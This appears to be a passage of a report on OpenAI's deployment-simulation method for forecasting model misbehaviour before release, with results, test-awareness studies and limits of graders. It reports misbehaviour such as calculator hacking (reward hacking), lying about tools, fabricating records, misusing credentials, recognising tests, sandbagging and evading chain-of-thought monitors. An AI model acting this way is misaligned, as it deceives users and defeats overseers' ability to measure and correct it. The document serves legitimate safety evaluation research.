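The argument for letting a tester's doubt block a release is that human testers can notice things nobody has specified. The review loses this advantage if a doubt counts only once the tester can explain and measure it. Delaying a release can also do less harm than going ahead. Delaying the GPT-4o update by two weeks would have postponed some improvements, while releasing it exposed people to a model that could encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI could at least restore the old version within days, but if an agent has deleted files or broken into another company's system, restoring the old model does not undo the damage.

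However, doubts are common, and many will be false alarms. Lambert says that models that seem strange are a normal part of development, and that it can be very hard to identify what is wrong with them. Suppose five in every 100 updates have a serious fault, and testers doubt 60% of the faulty updates and 20% of the others. They would doubt three faulty updates and 19 good ones. Blocking every update they doubt would be worthwhile only if releasing a faulty one did more than about six times as much harm as delaying a good one. That may well be true for a model that millions of people ask for personal advice, but not for every small change.

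The rule also becomes stricter as a company adds testers. If each of 20 testers independently has a 5% chance of objecting to a good model, at least one will object 64% of the time. A company that wanted fewer delays could hire fewer testers or choose people who rarely object. If a tester has a doubt but no reason for it, developers don't know what to fix, so it is unclear when the block should end.

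A temporary block avoids much of this difficulty. OpenAI could pause the release for a few days and give the doubtful tester 20 pairs of replies, one from each version, without saying which is which. If she identifies the new version in at least 16 pairs, she is almost certainly detecting a real difference, because someone guessing would do that well only about 0.6% of the time. She would not have to explain the difference. The result would not show that the difference is harmful, since she could recognise a harmless change in tone just as easily. But her colleagues would have 20 pairs to study, and with the GPT-4o update, someone might have noticed that the new replies agreed with the user too often.

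## Replaying real conversations through an unreleased model

OpenAI's tests missed the sycophancy in the GPT-4o update because nobody had written a test for it. The company's researchers have since developed a method that doesn't need special prompts for each fault. They take real conversations that users had with an older model, remove a reply and have the unreleased model write a new one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) calls this deployment simulation and tests it on data from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

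### From an old conversation to a forecast

A prefix here is the recorded part of a conversation up to and including one of the user's messages. The procedure is as follows:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with a released model, Y. They keep each prefix and delete everything after it.
2. The unreleased model, X, writes the next reply in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
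3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the researchers' list.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to the list and fix a grader for each one, which is a language model with written instructions for recognising that fault. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast, and they freeze it.
5. After the release, they run the same graders on X's real conversations and compare the rates.

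If the setting is faithful, the forecast and the real rate of a fault $c$ differ in only one respect:

$$\text{forecast}=\mathbb E_{h\sim D_Y}\big[P_X(c\mid h)\big],\qquad \text{real rate}=\mathbb E_{h\sim D_X}\big[P_X(c\mid h)\big].$$

Here $P_X(c\mid h)$ is the probability that X commits the fault after the prefix $h$, and $D_Y$ and $D_X$ are the distributions of prefixes that occur when Y and X, respectively, are in use. The researchers can run X as often as they like, so they don't need importance weights and avoid the long product of ratios that ruined the baker's estimate.

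Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is a long exchange with a lonely user, and the new model encourages dependence in 1% of these and never elsewhere. The forecast rate is one in 100,000 conversations. If the new model's warmer manner makes such exchanges three times as common, the real rate will be three in 100,000, though the replay would still have revealed the fault. But if the new model comes with a tool that the old one lacked, the replayed prefixes include no uses of it, so the forecast rate for a fault that depends on the tool is zero.

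The replay also stops after one reply, much as NAVSIM scores a four-second plan from a position that a human driver reached. If the old model refused a request and the user gave up, the records contain no later messages on which to test the new model. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in the estimates.

### Twenty faults and three models

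The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" versions, which write out their reasoning (the chain of thought) before they reply. The researchers used software to remove identifying details and included only conversations from people who let OpenAI train on their data. They excluded temporary chats, company accounts and conversations with attached files. The rates therefore describe only this part of ChatGPT's use, and people with sensitive questions may well prefer temporary chats.

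The graders looked for 20 faults. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and nine concern honesty and similar matters, such as inventing a tool's result or claiming to work in the background. All were rare in GPT-5.4's real conversations, with rates from about 2 to 320 per 100,000 replies.

Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day, so they could not have fitted the forecasts to the results. However, OpenAI did not have the improved forecasts when it released the model. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective.

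They compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One was Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test that covers nine of the harmful-content faults and uses real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. The other was to assume that each fault would stay as common as it was with the previous model.

### More common or less common

A release reviewer may first want to know which faults will become more common. Among the nine faults that both tests cover, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%). Across all 20 faults, the simulation got the direction right for 84% of changes of at least that size.

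Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were for extremist content, where none of the models gave an unsafe answer on that test, so it predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right nine times out of ten and Challenging Prompts seven times out of ten. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and Challenging Prompts nine times, about the same as guessing.

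Before release, a reviewer can judge the size of a change only from the prediction. Based on the rounded figures in the published table, the simulation predicted 12 changes of at least 1.5-fold for these nine faults, and it got the direction right for ten of them. In one of the two errors, it predicted that GPT-5.2's help with violent wrongdoing would fall by more than half, but it rose by about a quarter.

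### Forecasting the rate itself

The simulation was less successful at predicting how common each fault would be. The table shows six of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Fault | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
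| Encouraging emotional reliance | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Stating facts it has marked as false or doubtful | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The first row shows the method's best result. Lying about tools became three times as common, and the forecast was within 5% of the new rate. The fourth row is more worrying because it concerns a risk that OpenAI's release process left out in 2025. The simulation predicted a slight fall, but the rate rose to two and a half times its old level.

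OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (Williams et al., 2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the forecasts for all three models. It also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here because some faults are always about 100 times as common as others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for repeating GPT-5.2's rates.

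The formal comparison came out the same way. The researchers had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat the assumption of unchanged rates, and the data did not support it ($p=0.66$). They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the real counts:

$$-\big(K\ln p+(N-K)\ln(1-p)\big),$$

where $p$ is the forecast rate and $K$ is the number of cases among $N$ replies. A lower score is better. Per 100,000 replies, the simulation gained 97 points over the no-change assumption on lying about tools, but lost 100 on the doubtful facts and 57 on calculator hacking. Over all 20 faults it finished 65 points behind, although it had the better score on 11 of them.

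The result looked better at first because the registered GPT-5.2 rate for the doubtful facts was miscopied as 74 instead of 268, which made the no-change assumption look worse than it was. Williams and colleagues found the error after they had seen the outcomes, and report the corrected result even though it goes against their method.

The simulation forecast the rates of six of the nine faults better than Challenging Prompts did. To test whether this could be luck, the researchers tried every combination of signs for the nine score differences. Of the 512 combinations, 24 gave the simulation at least as large an advantage, so $p=24/512$, or 0.047. They caution that this result is not confirmed, because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes. With the forecasts from before the release, the advantage was not statistically significant ($p=0.13$).

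The simulation did better for faults whose rates changed substantially. Its forecast was closer to the new rate than the old rate was for 8 of the 11 faults that changed by at least 1.5-fold, compared with 3 of the 9 that changed less. This comparison favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 for all 11. Still, reviewers most need to know about these larger changes, and they can never foresee them by assuming the old rates will hold.

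All these rates depend on the graders' judgments. If a grader misses half the cases both before and after release, the forecast can match the measured rate even though the true rate is twice as high. False alarms distort the rate more when failures are rare. GPT-5.4's measured rate of unsafe help with self-harm was 3.7 per 100,000, so wrongly flagging two ordinary replies per 100,000 would account for more than half of it. OpenAI had validated these graders for earlier safety reports, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the graders may be imperfect.

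### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in training without doing what its developers wanted. Calculator hacking appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers know of no other significant new misalignment in ChatGPT traffic from the period they studied.

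An automated audit of simulated GPT-5.1 replies found the fault. The conversation prefixes came from GPT-5, but the fault did not have to be present in those older records because GPT-5.1 produced it in response to ordinary requests. Challenging Prompts could not have revealed it, because that test covers only harmful content and someone has to know about a fault before collecting prompts that cause it.

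This success was retrospective and involved a fairly common fault. For GPT-5.4, the researchers audited about 700,000 real conversations after release and found no new faults. They conclude that no new fault occurred at a rate above about 2.9 per 100,000. A fault at that rate would appear 20 times on average in 700,000 conversations, with about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there are at most ten unknown kinds of fault, the chance that any of them is that common yet appears fewer than ten times is at most 5%. But the argument depends on the audit detecting every new fault that appears at least ten times, and the researchers have shown that it works on only one real fault, calculator hacking.

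The same fault produced the worst forecast. The simulation predicted a calculator hacking rate of 1.7 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A reviewer who trusted the forecast would have expected the rate to fall to less than a sixth of GPT-5.2's, but it more than tripled.

### Old prefixes or an unfaithful copy

A forecast can be wrong because people talk to the new model differently, or because the test setting differs from the real product. After the release, Williams and colleagues could separate the two. They let GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from its own real conversations, and wrote the rate of a fault in that replay as $r(5.4\to5.4)$. With $r(5.4\to5.2)$ for the original forecast and $r(5.4)$ for the real rate, the error is a product:

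$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}.$$

The first factor on the right is the effect of using old prefixes. The second is the effect of the test environment, because it compares the same model on the same prefixes. The two effects can cancel, so a forecast can be right by accident, for example when old prefixes double the rate of a fault and the test environment halves it.

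The largest errors came mostly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error for any fault would have been a factor of about 2.5. The error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the environment must have made it at least eight times too rare (21 / 2.5 = 8.4). Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the software that serves real users. They say they have since fixed this.

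OpenAI considers this good news, because engineers can improve a test environment more easily than they can predict how people will use a new model. They can also measure part of the environment's error before a release by replaying the old model on its own conversations. The replay of GPT-5.2 gave a harassment rate of 37.6 per 100,000, but the real rate was 56. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 36.5, and scaling it up by the same proportion gives about 54, much closer to the real rate of 63.4. However, the same correction would have made the forecast for non-violent wrongdoing worse.

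The small effect of old prefixes may not generalize, because these models succeeded one another within months and did much the same job, so people had little reason to change how they used them. Williams and colleagues warn against applying the result to a model with a major new ability or tool. Traffic also changes while a single model is in use. For a typical fault, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Changes to the standing instructions during each release may explain some of this variation, but it still suggests that a developer should take prefixes from the most recent weeks.

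### Simulated tools for agents

An agent that writes software may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and what each call returns depends on files and services outside the conversation. A developer usually cannot recreate all of these as they were during the original conversation. She also cannot safely run an unreleased agent on the live ones, because it might delete or leak real data.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model play the part of the tools. They tried this with about 120,000 recorded tasks from OpenAI employees' use of Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, GPT-5.5 took over for the final turn, and GPT-5.4 also wrote the tools' responses. It had four aids:

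- The original record, so that an identical command could get the identical result, including a temporary failure.
- A copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands that didn't need outside access.
- A searchable collection of earlier tool calls and responses.
- Read-only access to some network services.

To measure realism, the researchers showed another GPT-5.4 model one real and one simulated continuation and asked which was real. The model picked the simulated one as real 11.6% of the time when the simulation was made without the aids, and 49.5% of the time when it was made with all four. Guessing would give 50%.

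That is a large improvement, but the judge and the simulator were versions of the same model, and the researchers had refined their instructions over eight rounds. A more capable judge might find differences that GPT-5.4 missed. The first of these aids helps least when the new agent takes a very different path from the old one, because the new agent's commands have no recorded results. The simulator then has to guess, as the video model does when a weak policy closes the gripper beside the cup.

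A better check is whether the replay reproduces the real rates of misaligned behaviour. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own Codex work with simulated tools, the simulated rates were "just about, within error bars" of the real ones, according to OpenAI. For GPT-5.5, the simulation predicted more misalignment than for GPT-5.4 in most categories. Williams and colleagues do not report how that prediction compared with GPT-5.5's later behaviour.

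### Public conversations for outside evaluators

Only OpenAI has access to its private conversations, but Sheahan and Carroll (2026) point out in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that governments and independent researchers also need to know how models behave under realistic conditions. They therefore repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Researchers built it by offering users free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish their conversations.

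Each of the three newer models wrote a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The public version was right in 63.9% of predictions about which of two models would misbehave less. That is better than chance but would be a weak basis for blocking a release.

Outsiders usually cannot see a model's chain of thought either. When the graders for misalignment worked without it, the average error rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. WildChat consists of conversations with OpenAI's older models, so nobody knows yet whether it would predict the behavior of another company's models equally well.

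Outsiders could also work inside the company. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI studying how well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

### One failure in ten million conversations

A replay of ordinary conversations is a poor way to look for very rare faults. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations, which a simulation of one million would be unlikely to contain. The chance that it appears at least once is

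$$1-(1-10^{-7})^{10^6}\approx 0.095,$$

or about 10%. For a 95% chance, the developer would have to replay about 30 million conversations. Even then she might have a single example, far fewer than the ten that the audit's guarantee assumes. If the released model has 100 million conversations a day, the failure will happen about ten times a day.

OpenAI puts the practical limit of its experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages. To detect rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the bias, as Uesato and colleagues did with their simulated humanoid, or using methods such as the extreme-value forecasts from Jones and colleagues. None of these methods would reveal a failure that depends on an ability that wasn't needed in any of the old conversations.

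### Whether the model can tell it is being tested

Replayed conversations also seem to cause much less evaluation awareness than written tests. Williams and colleagues looked for three signs of it in GPT-5.2. They gave whole conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each was real use or a test. They also had monitors search GPT-5.2's chain of thought for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for metagaming, OpenAI's term for any reasoning about how people oversee the model.

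| Sign | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model labels it a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | within a factor of 2.6 of real use | 0.84–76% |
| Says it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | within a factor of 2.6 of real use | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |

The traditional tests included public maths problems, private coding tasks and scenarios meant to elicit deception. Many were recognisable as tests from their format, such as an exam question or an instruction to produce a file called solution.py. When the copy misclassified real conversations as tests, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

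These figures show that the replay adds few clues that the model is being tested, at least when GPT-5.2 continues conversations that GPT-5.2 began. A newer model continuing an older one's conversations might detect that the earlier replies don't sound like its own. Two of the three measures also detect only what a model writes down. According to thezvi, GPT-6 Astra could already recognise tests without saying so, and OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

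This affects the forecasts as well. The grader for doubtful facts flags information that the model presents as true after indicating in its chain of thought that it isn't. If a later model stops writing its doubts there, the measured rate will fall even if its answers are no more honest.

### A test that made models look worse

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models behaved in one OpenAI safety test with how the same models behaved at comparable points in real, anonymised Codex work. The test measures whether an agent heeds warnings it comes across during a long task. The models behaved worse in the test than in real work, which is the opposite of the usual worry that a model will behave well only because it knows it is being watched.

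All six models did worse in the test than in real use, with success rates 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models wrote that they were being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in real use. The real-use range is far higher than the 0.018% for GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT, but it comes from different models doing a different kind of work.

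Success depended more on how a model classified the test. When a model correctly classified it as a test of respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 46.1% overall. The success rate fell to 22.8% when a model classified it as a test of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model will read in order to take control of it. A model that mistakes a genuine warning for a planted instruction will treat ignoring it as the safe response.

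Those success rates alone could not show that the guess caused the behaviour, because the runs with correct guesses may also have had clearer warnings. Hsu and Arnesen therefore varied what they told the models beforehand. Telling them only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference. Naming the correct objective raised the success rate substantially, and naming the wrong one lowered it.

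A test like this can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose two models both succeed 61.3% of the time after a right guess and 22.8% after a wrong one. If the first guesses right in 80% of runs and the second in 50%, they score about 54% and 42%. A reviewer would see a safety gap of nearly 12 points between two models that differ only in how they interpret the test. Hsu and Arnesen found the largest gaps between test and real use in the models that most often stated a wrong objective.

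The study is limited because it matches test cases to real ones only approximately and covers only six models and a single test from one company. A model may also take fewer risks at work because real warnings are easier to understand, which would widen the gap without any guess about objectives. The results do not show that safety tests are generally too harsh. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's warning that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. They could then hide dangerous abilities by deliberately doing badly, which is known as sandbagging.

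OpenAI has begun directly tracking the gap between tests and real use. It can do this only once people are using a model, and only for situations that have already occurred in real use.

### Three kinds of evidence

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) describes using these methods together. Fixed tests measure known risks, so the company can compare models and notice when an old fault returns. Monitoring covers training and use inside the company, and the statement also counts deployment simulation as monitoring. In adversarial auditing, AI agents use a lot of computing power to search for ways to make a model misbehave.

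According to Infobae, the audits found models that had used other people's credentials to finish a task or made up records without telling the user. Auditors look for the worst cases, so their findings cannot show how often these failures happen in ordinary use. RBC-Ukraine also notes this limit in its account of the statement. A replay estimates how often failures happen in ordinary use but misses very rare ones.

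OpenAI also reports that models get better at recognising tests with each generation, so a setting that seemed real to one model may look artificial to the next. Even in a replay of a real conversation, a model may notice that a simulated tool's response is inconsistent with an earlier one and change its behaviour. The 49.5% that GPT-5.4's judge gave the simulated tools would therefore need to be measured again for every new model, preferably with a judge at least as capable as the model under test.

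Anthropic is similarly making its own tests more realistic by starting scenarios from real internal transcripts and running them on realistic infrastructure. It considers this insufficient by itself, partly because its measures of evaluation awareness are imperfect.

Developers can also build tests from employees' use of a new model. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that it had paused limited internal use of a new long-running model after that use revealed new faults. The company turned the incidents into tests and found that models that improved on these tests also behaved more safely in later use. It argues that a useful test should match real tasks in both length and type, which is difficult for a replay that regenerates only one turn.
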